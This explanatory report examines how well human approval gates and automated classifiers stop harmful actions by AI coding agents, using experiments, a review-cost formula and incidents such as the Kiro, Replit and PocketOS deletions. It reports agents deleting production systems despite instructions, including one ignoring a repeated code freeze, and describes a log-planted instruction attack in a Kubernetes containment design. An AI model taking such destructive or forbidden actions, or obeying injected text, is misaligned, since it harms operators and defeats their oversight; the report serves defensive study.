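The best recent figures on approval come from coding agents, which may ask for permission many times in a session. Until recently, Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default before running commands or editing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

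A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were bad. The same users' response to plans is more revealing. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt often shows a technical command. But people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how many dangerous commands users approved.

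Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About 43% of active command-line users had written a rule that always allows a program such as Python. Such a rule in effect allows nearly any command, because the agent can put any code in a Python script.

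This behaviour results from approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop examining them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems between agents and file systems, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action's effect (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. People usually file reports when something has gone wrong, so these counts help explain failures but do not show how often approval fails.

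### Experiments with known bad requests

Measuring what reviewers catch requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

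Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model classifies each action as safe or dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that a tester approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so also requiring human approval would have raised the total stopped slightly, from 937 to 943.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing only about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who reach their fiftieth prompt may also be those who click fastest.

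These testers may have been less careful than people working on their own systems, because they worked in a test environment and had no project to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and four that did not. Those four all used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where studies did find the bias among experts on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. A database engineer who will have to repair the damage may therefore do better than 13.6%. Assuming so without a test would be risky, because the engineer also sees far more routine requests than a participant in an experiment.

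Reviewers did much better in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Each of 80 unpaid volunteers reviewed 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six malicious. Many of the malicious requests looked fine in isolation. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a reviewer has to know what went into the file to spot the violation.

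Each volunteer used one of four displays. With a plain prompt, people stopped 45% of the malicious requests. They stopped 56.7% when the prompt included the exact arguments, and 67.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. They stopped the most, 75.8%, with a display that reorganised the same facts around the combined effect of the action, for example by showing that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

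*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people with no software background. In the simplest version, 34 participants approved or denied all 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants stopped 59.6% of them. They may have allowed some of the rest deliberately. Adding $12 of travel insurance, for example, exceeds the agent's instructions, but the traveller may be glad to have it. About 88% of participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling.

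| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the share of bad requests in real work is probably much closer to that in Anthropic's experiment than in the other two. When half of the requests are malicious, a reviewer soon learns to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. The 60% and 76% figures may therefore be unreliable predictors of how staff will perform.

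### Which remedies improve review

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and there is weaker evidence that organising it better also helps. After adjustment, the combined-effect display did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision with the combined-effect display, 38.6 with the log and 16.3 with a plain prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 bad requests with the log and the same number with the combined-effect display, so one summary sentence may be too short for such cases.

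A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on how people check an agent's completed work. A new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the shopping cart contained only two. An approval screen, like the receipts in UT Austin's lecture, should therefore take its facts from the target system.

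In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the study, overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative designs but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that cutting the number of requests could help with fatigue, but doing so did not help in Yan's study. In one version, a model let eight ordinary actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. These participants stopped 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly fewer than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. An 18-action session may be too short to cause much fatigue, so the study does not rule out a benefit over a full working day.

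In another version, participants first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. This cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the prompt came, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Selection may explain part of this gap, because participants who chose "never" for a category received no prompts for it. Participants felt about equally in control in all versions, so asking staff whether they feel in control is a poor way to test a gate.

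Any organisation could copy the method in Anthropic's experiment by planting a few harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many the reviewers refuse. The software must ensure that approving a planted request has no effect. The count measures detection under real working conditions, including long queues. None of these experiments tested whether regular planted requests also keep reviewers alert. Too many could waste time and teach staff to assume that anything alarming is only a test.

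### A formula for the risk threshold

A reviewer prevents a loss only if the action is wrong and the reviewer catches it. On average, a review is therefore worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, L is the loss avoided by stopping it, and c is the cost of the review and the delay. Dividing both sides by p × d gives the smallest loss at which review pays:

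L > c ÷ (p × d)

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an agent's requests are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those, and each review costs $40. Most of the $40 would be the cost of waiting, since a few minutes of staff time costs much less. Review then saves money only if a wrong action would lose more than 40 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $3,333. If reviewers catch only 20%, that threshold rises to $10,000. An organisation that assumes 60% based on a short experiment, when its staff actually catch 20%, would hold many actions for which review costs more than it saves.

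L covers only the damage that the review can still prevent. If a good backup exists, L is the cost of restoring it plus the disruption, not the full value of the data. L also depends on when the review happens. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end of a task as the dominant practice in current agents. By then, an irreversible deletion has already happened, so L is zero.

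The loss must also include harm to people outside the organisation. In Michigan, a wrong fraud finding mainly harmed the claimant, while the state received the penalty. Penalties and interest held in the state's fund for them grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. An agency that counted only losses to its own budget could have concluded that a wrong finding cost it nothing, so the formula would never have justified a review.

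### Why weak review does not justify large risks

Under the formula, an organisation with poor reviewers should stop reviewing only the actions with smaller potential losses. If an action has the same 2% chance of error but would cause a $1 million loss, the expected loss without review is $20,000. A reviewer who catches just 20% of errors reduces that by $4,000 at a cost of $40, so the review is well worth having. It still leaves an expected loss of $16,000 on each such request.

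The break-even point shows only whether review is better than no review. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the organisation has to look at the expected loss with review, p × (1 − d) × L. If that is too large, the organisation needs another control, such as a deny rule or a limit on how much one action can affect. A second reviewer may add little if both reviewers see the same misleading screen.

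Averages are also a poor guide to losses that an organisation could not survive. A company might reasonably accept a thousand separate 2% chances of losing $5,000, since the total is fairly predictable. It should not accept a 2% chance of losing its only customer database just because the average loss is acceptable. Estimates of p are weakest for these actions because they happen too rarely to leave much of a record.

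### What wrongful refusals add

Reviewers also refuse good requests. If f is the chance that they refuse a correct action and B is the cost of that refusal, review pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

With p at 2%, d at 60%, f at 10% and B at $200, wrongful refusals add $19.60 to the cost of the average review, which raises the break-even loss from $3,333 to about $4,967. B can be much higher when the request is urgent. At a benefits agency, for example, a wrongful refusal could leave someone without a payment they need for rent.

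Because most requests are normally correct, even a small rise in wrongful refusals can outweigh a large improvement in detection. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the share of correct decisions rose from 68.3% with a plain prompt to 80.8% with the combined-effect display. But half of the requests were malicious. If only 2% had been, and people had behaved the same way, the share of correct decisions would have fallen from about 91% with the plain prompt to 86% with the display, because the display also led people to refuse more good requests. Leaving aside the extra reading time, the display could still be worth using if a bad approval did more than about nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. This is easily true of deleting a production database but probably not of renaming a file.

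### How many requests can reviewers handle?

Suppose an organisation's agents make 600 requests a day and a proper review of each takes four minutes. Reviewing them all would take 40 hours, or five people working eight hours each without a break. With two reviewers, the organisation could give each request about a minute and a half or leave more than half of them waiting. US officials were arguing about this kind of shortage in October 2026.

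Decisions in the experiments were much quicker. Hossain and colleagues recorded medians of 16 to 39 seconds, and Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds per action when they reviewed everything. But the participants in these experiments had everything they needed on the screen. An engineer who has to check whether a backup works needs longer, as does a benefits officer who has to call a claimant. If a manager meets the target by cutting the time per review, d may fall without anyone noticing, since the approval log would look the same.

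At an error rate of 2%, 12 of the 600 requests would be wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of these would stop about seven a day, while those who catch 20% would stop two or three. If they also refused 10% of the good requests, they would block about 59 of those a day.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that human approval does not scale unless a policy selects the requests that need it and gives reviewers the relevant context. The error rates in Anthropic's earlier post give a rough estimate of how much review time selection could save. Its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. At those rates, it would flag about 12 of the 600 requests, and roughly 10 of those 12 would be wrong actions. Reviewing them would take less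 than an hour instead of 40 hours, but about two wrong actions a day would pass without a person seeing them.

If the organisation blocked every flagged request, it would stop about 10 of the 12 wrong actions, but also block two or three good ones. If it sent the flagged requests to people who caught 60% of the wrong ones, it would stop only about six. Adding a person could make the gate weaker, as in Yan's study, where the model had flagged every excessive action but participants approved 46% of them. Human judgement is more useful for approving good actions that the classifier has blocked, or for deciding cases where the software lacks evidence. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people those uncertain cases, with a clear statement of what is missing.

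In the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without agreeing to overwrite its history. The user knows what they meant, so they could easily catch this kind of error if the approval prompt makes the consequence clear.

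### Evidence for removing an approval

Before an organisation removes approval from a class of actions, it should define the class by its effects. "Deletes a temporary copy that the agent created today" is a workable class, but "uses the delete tool" is too broad because it could include deleting the production database. The organisation then needs to estimate p from what the actions actually did, not from the approval rate, which will be high whenever reviewers approve by reflex, even if the actions are bad.

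A lack of complaints doesn't show that automated decisions were correct. Michigan's claimants took only 4,955 fraud findings from the MiDAS period through appeals. When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency checked the findings nobody had appealed, it reversed roughly 44,000 of them. Some people had never received the notices, and others learned of them after the deadline. Someone has to examine a random sample of completed actions, including those nobody has questioned.

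The sample must be larger when the possible loss is larger. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing n correct actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. So 300 correct actions in a row are reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided that the actions are independent and similar to future ones.

This can be combined with the threshold formula. With the same $40 cost and 60% detection rate, and ignoring wrongful refusals, review costs more than it saves on a potential $5,000 loss when p is below about 1.3%. About 225 correct actions would support that conclusion. For a $1 million loss, p would have to be below about 0.007%, which would take 45,000 correct actions to support. An agent that took such an action ten times a day would need more than 12 years to build that record, and the organisation would probably have replaced its model many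 times by then. A good record can justify removing approval from frequent actions where mistakes cost little, but it is hardly ever enough for rare actions where mistakes are very costly.

For higher-stakes actions, the organisation would need evidence that another control works at least as well as the reviewers. The fairest test gives both the same bad requests and counts the good requests each one blocks. Anthropic's comparison did the first part for clearly dangerous commands. The test cases should also be new to the people who built the control. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases and then tested the improved version on a set Anthropic had never seen. Across all the cases, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate for ordinary errors could be quite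 different.

Results from real use are also valuable, but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. An organisation could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning similar low-risk requests to manual approval or auto mode for a few weeks.

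If the case for removing approval depends on being able to undo the action, someone should first carry out the recovery on a realistic copy and time it. The organisation can then remove approval for a small share of actions in the class and keep checking a random sample. It should restore approval if the sampled error rate rises above the break-even point. It should also restore approval when the model, the tools or the agent's permissions change, since the earlier record may no longer apply.

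Anthropic has made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It conceded in an earlier post that switching to auto mode's classifier is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully check every action. An organisation that keeps human approval for high-stakes changes should plant test cases among them to find out whether its reviewers are that careful.

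## The December 2025 Amazon outage involving the Kiro coding agent

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, was interrupted in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. The four said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment here means the servers, settings and other resources that a service runs on.

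An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the event interrupted a single service used for cost management. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. The deletion claim therefore relies on accounts from anonymous employees. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date for the event.

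### Two accounts of the same event

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* is one of the fullest summaries of the newspaper's report. Amazon replied in a blog post and in statements to several news outlets.

| | Employees, according to the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | User error, in the form of misconfigured access controls |
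| Permissions | The agent had the same permissions as its operator | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | No second person had to approve | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Scale | 13 hours, "small but entirely foreseeable" | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other events | An earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another coding assistant | No second event affected AWS |

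Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

The two accounts of the December event are also largely compatible, since an agent can choose a bad action and a badly configured role can allow it. Amazon argues that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or with a manual action. This is right about the permissions, which would have let a person delete the environment too, but less convincing about the likelihood. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* describes the task as a minor bug fix, and few engineers would delete a live environment for that.

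After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that user error was the whole problem. But peer review can catch mistakes by both people and agents, so the new rule is weak evidence for or against that claim.

### Which gate could have stopped the deletion?

If the employees are right about the deletion, Kiro's authorisation prompt was the first chance to stop it. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default and users configure which actions it can take. So either the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding it, or someone had changed the default, but Amazon has not said which. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was reviewing each step.

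Such a prompt is a weak gate for a production system. A user who can turn it off can bypass it, and even when it is on, the person who answers it is the engineer who gave the agent the job and wants it finished. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers in that position approved the dangerous command.

The role's permissions were a stronger gate. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job, and AWS checks each request against them. If the engineer's role had not included permission to delete this environment, AWS would have refused the request however Kiro was set up. Amazon says this is the gate that failed. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", so AWS presumably applied the permissions as configured and allowed a request that it should have refused. An organisation can look for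 this problem in advance by listing each role's permissions, and can then remove those its holders never use. Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally be unable to run commands in production.

Approval by a second person might well have prevented the outage, because the action was so out of proportion to the task. A colleague who read "delete the Cost Explorer environment" could have questioned it without understanding the bug. According to the Financial Times, AWS normally required this approval, but the engineers in both incidents could make changes without it.

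It is unclear whether Amazon's new rule closes this gap. The company describes it as peer review for production access, but The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. Suppose a colleague approves an engineer's access to fix a bug, and the agent then deletes the environment. Everyone has followed the rule, but no second person has seen the deletion. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the colleague's approval of the exact command.

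A block on destructive commands would not have depended on anyone's judgement at the time. Cloud providers offer deletion protection, a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone switches the setting off. The engineer Alexey Grigorev adopted it after Claude Code destroyed the live version of his course website, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which made the automation misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. AWS support helped him recover the data. He also added more backups in more places and daily tests of whether they could be restored. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, none of these measures changed the agent.

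A role that can delete an environment may also be able to switch off its deletion protection, a weakness that matters in the Kiro case. An agent whose deletion is refused may respond by disabling the protection, so permission to do that has to belong to a different role. A block that looks only for the word "delete" can also miss a replacement, because some cloud tools apply what looks like an ordinary settings change by deleting a resource and creating a new one. Technical checks on the planned change can detect this.

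### How inherited permissions defeat an approval rule

According to the Financial Times's sources, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. This arrangement is convenient because the agent can start work without new accounts or settings, but it can also make an approval rule useless without anyone changing the rule.

Suppose a company requires approval whenever an agent deletes something in production but lets its senior engineers delete things without approval. If a senior engineer starts an agent that uses the engineer's credentials, the agent's deletion request reaches the cloud provider as a valid request from the engineer. The rule for agents never applies, because nothing in the request shows that an agent sent it. The log will also name the engineer, which makes it harder to work out afterwards whether the engineer or the agent chose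 the action.

Even a rule that covers everyone can fail if it allows exemptions. A company may exempt a few experienced operators so that they can act quickly in an emergency, trusting them to know when to hold back. An agent that inherits an operator's role gets the exemption without the operator's experience. It may also use the exemption much more often, since it can try dozens of commands in the time a person takes to type one. Amazon has not explained why its engineers needed no second approval, but an exemption attached to their role would fit both accounts.

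An agent running under an account with approval rights could approve its own request if the system checks only that the approval came from such an account. To prevent this, the system has to confirm that the approver is a different person from the one whose credentials made the request, and the agent must not be able to use the approver's login.

The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and limit it to the permissions that appear on two lists:

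agent's permissions = engineer's permissions ∩ permissions needed for the task

The symbol ∩ means "in both". Suppose an engineer can read logs, edit code, restart the service and delete the environment, but fixing a bug requires only reading logs and editing code. The agent then gets only those two permissions, and the cloud provider refuses a deletion even if the engineer clicks "approve". The agent's permissions are also limited to the engineer's own, because otherwise someone could use an agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

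Someone has to write the list for each type of task, and if it is too short, the agent will keep getting stuck. Engineers may then go back to letting it use their own credentials. Engineers at Amazon could be strongly tempted to do this, as the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

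A restricted credential can also allow more than its owner believes. Techzine reports that the token used in the PocketOS deletion was meant for a limited function but gave broad permissions. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Before giving an agent a credential, a company could use it to attempt a forbidden deletion on a disposable copy and check that the provider blocks it.

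### Replit's code freeze

The Replit deletion of July 2025 is easier to analyse because the user described it publicly. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the system. According to @IT, he told the agent 11 times, in ordinary language, not to make changes. The agent still selected recreating the database tables as the cleanest fix, and it had the access to do so.

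Kiro reportedly also chose to delete and rebuild. Rebuilding can look like a clean fix when an agent works from code, because the code describes a table's structure but not the customer records in it. Lemkin had explicitly forbidden any change, whereas nobody has reported that the Amazon engineers forbade a deletion. If Lemkin's freeze had also removed the agent's permission to write to the live database, the database would have rejected the command.

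Researchers at Texas A&M University recreated reported agent incidents in 108 offline tests. A program judged the harm by inspecting the final state of the files and data rather than relying on the agent's account. HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト 主要5モデルのミス再発率は最大3割* reports that 72 of the tests produced real harm. The most common root causes were acting on the wrong target (23 tests) and permissions that allowed a serious action without confirmation or a limit (21). Repeating a rule such as "don't change anything" in the user's instructions did not prevent most of the harm.

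More recent deletions are no better documented. The September 2026 case in which an agent followed Windows junctions into live files rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar. In October, sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had deleted the finished season of a television show from a production server. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions and found that only 24% came with a full disclosure of the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

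### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had a separate series of failures in early March 2026, which the company says did not involve AWS. NDTV describes two of them, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The coding assistant Amazon Q was part of the cause, according to the documents. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

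Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. The edit alone does not show whether Amazon was correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

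If Amazon's version is right, an approval gate on agents would not have helped, because a person made the change. A gate on the change itself might have helped, although a reviewer who trusted the same wiki could have approved it. The failure on 5 March is closer to the Kiro case. Amazon had an approval process, but a change could reach customers without passing through it.

The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Financial Times, citing an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of e-commerce services, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this to Fortune. In its blog post, Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

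But the internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of a rule aimed at AI. The two do not necessarily conflict, because the reset covered changes to important systems whether or not AI had helped make them.

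A rule based on the affected system is also easier to enforce, because software can identify that system but often cannot detect whether AI contributed to the change. The engineer who relied on the outdated wiki might not have considered the change AI-assisted, and might therefore not have asked for a senior sign-off. However, even trivial changes to those 335 systems have to wait for two reviewers. Treadwell called the extra steps temporary and said Amazon would invest in longer-lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

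## Availability and dependency checks on cloud changes

Before a cloud change, software can look up some of the facts a reviewer would want, such as how many copies of a service are running and what else uses a database. Many of these checks run on Kubernetes, the usual system for managing containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Kubernetes keeps a chosen number of copies of each program running across a group of machines called a cluster. Each copy runs in a unit called a pod.

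### From an alert to a restart

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes a reference architecture for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, for example by planting an instruction in a log that the agent reads. Each limit on the agent therefore has to hold whatever the agent attempts.

In the paper's main example, an alert reports errors in a production checkout service. One agent reads the logs and sends a summary to a second agent, the planner, which never sees the raw logs. The planner proposes restarting the service, but it can only send its request to a gateway because it has no network route to the Kubernetes API server, which accepts every change to the cluster.

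The gateway passes the tool's name and arguments to a policy engine. The arguments matter because the same tool can set the number of copies to six or to zero. Policy requires approval for a restart in production, so the gateway holds the request and shows an on-call engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run. The approval expires and covers only that call, which is identified by a hash.

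A tool server, which holds the credentials the agent lacks, then sends the change to the API server. The API server checks whether the account may make this kind of change, then checks the content of the change against a second set of rules, a step called admission. The paper's sample rules stop agents from deleting services, scaling them to zero or altering the cluster's own control components. These rules deliberately overlap with the gateway's because an agent with a stolen token might get around the gateway but would still have to go through the API server.

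Admission rules for agents work only if they can identify an agent's requests. The paper's sample rules match accounts in a section of the cluster named "agents", but tool servers make the calls under their own accounts. The paper's list of components includes rules that match both kinds of account, so an operator who copied only the sample would miss the tool servers' calls. The architecture also lets an agent act under the name of the employee who made the request. Kubernetes then passes the employee's name to the admission rules, so rules for agents do not apply, the same weakness as in the Kiro case.

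How much an agent may do alone depends on the environment. It can read data and propose changes in any environment without approval, but in production a person has to review and merge a proposed change before it takes effect. In development, it can also take actions such as restarting or resizing a service without approval. In staging, where teams rehearse changes before release, it can take these actions but must notify people, and in production it needs approval. Destructive actions need approval in development and staging, and the admission rules forbid them in production.

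The sample gateway policy does not quite match these tiers. It has no rule allowing a restart in development, so it denies the restart by default. The paper presents its code as illustrative and lists inconsistent policies among the remaining risks. This mismatch would only inconvenience developers, but a policy looser than the tiers could let an unapproved change into production.

Each agent can also make only a limited number of changes per period. A circuit breaker stops it after repeated refusals, after repeated failed fixes to the same object, or when a change does not improve the signal that triggered the alert. Suppose checkout fails because a database is down, and the agent keeps restarting checkout. Every restart could pass the other checks while making the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers loops like this the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an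 attacker.

The paper evaluates its design analytically, mapping ten threats to the layers that should counter them and working through four scenarios. In one, an attacker uses a log line to instruct agents to scale checkout to zero. The gateway should reject the request, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the admission rules should reject it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks stopped, delay added or approvals required, but proposes testing each layer with the ones above it switched off. That test would be especially useful for the admission rules, because they could easily miss an agent's request.

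### What a dry run shows

In a dry run, the API server puts a request through its normal checks, including admission, but does not save the result. Software can compare that result with the current settings and display the difference. These steps reveal forbidden requests and unexpected edits before anyone has to decide whether to approve the change.

The difference covers stored settings and can be a poor guide to what will happen to running software. For example, a rolling restart changes a single timestamp in the description of a service's pods, which causes Kubernetes to replace every pod. An engineer who saw only the new timestamp could easily underestimate the action, so the request should also include the effect, such as "replaces all five copies of checkout, one at a time".

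### Are enough copies still running?

Kubernetes has a built-in availability check called a disruption budget, which sets the minimum number of healthy copies of a service. It applies when someone asks the API server to evict a pod, usually to empty a machine for maintenance. The calculation is

evictions allowed = healthy copies − required minimum

With five healthy copies and a minimum of four, the API server allows one eviction. If one copy is already down, the allowance is zero, and the server refuses to evict any of the four healthy copies. It recalculates the allowance at each request, so an engineer's approval from ten minutes earlier cannot force an eviction if a copy has crashed since. The server also lowers the allowance when it grants an eviction, so two agents cannot both claim the last permitted eviction.

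Teams can set the minimum number of healthy copies too high or too low. Requiring all five copies out of five blocks every eviction, and therefore routine maintenance. A minimum of four may be too low at busy times. If each copy handles 100 requests a second and traffic peaks at 450, four copies fall short by 50. A copy also counts as healthy if it passes a test that the developers wrote, and it can pass that test while failing to take payments.

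More seriously, the budget covers only evictions. It does not apply when someone deletes a pod directly, deletes the whole service, or reduces it from five copies to one. A rolling restart follows separate update settings, which by default let one of five copies be missing at a time. The budget also cannot prevent a machine from crashing, although the lost copy counts against it for later evictions. A disruption budget would therefore not apply to the restart in Podala Narasimha's example.

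An operator can close much of this gap with permissions that let the agent request evictions but not delete pods or edit the disruption budget. Resizing needs its own rule. The paper's sample forbids zero copies but would accept one. A rule that let the agent remove only one copy at a time would still allow it to go from five to one in four requests, so the rule needs a fixed minimum as well.

### What still uses this resource?

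A dependency check looks for anything that would break if a resource were deleted. Cloud platforms do some of this checking, but unevenly. AWS blocks the deletion of a private network that still contains subnets. It does not check whether stored data still needs an encryption key before the key is deleted. Instead, it imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the owner can cancel the deletion. Kubernetes delays the removal of storage that a pod is using, but it deletes a stored password immediately. Copies of a service that have already loaded the password keep running until they next restart, then fail to start. This can happen perhaps weeks later, when people may have forgotten the deletion.

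A fuller check combines code and configuration, which list declared dependencies, with traffic logs, which show the ones in use. Either source can miss a dependency. A payroll job that connects to a database once a month may not appear in a week of logs, so the logs have to cover the longest cycle of use, which may be a year for tax reports. Where that is impractical, the owner can disable the key or disconnect the database first and delete it only if nothing breaks.

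*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a check that covers both availability and dependencies in a large cloud provider's network. Before an agent repairs a device, software works out which services and customers a failed repair would affect. It also checks that other equipment can carry the load and that no other ongoing work would worsen the effect. If the possible impact exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the repair and refers it to a person.

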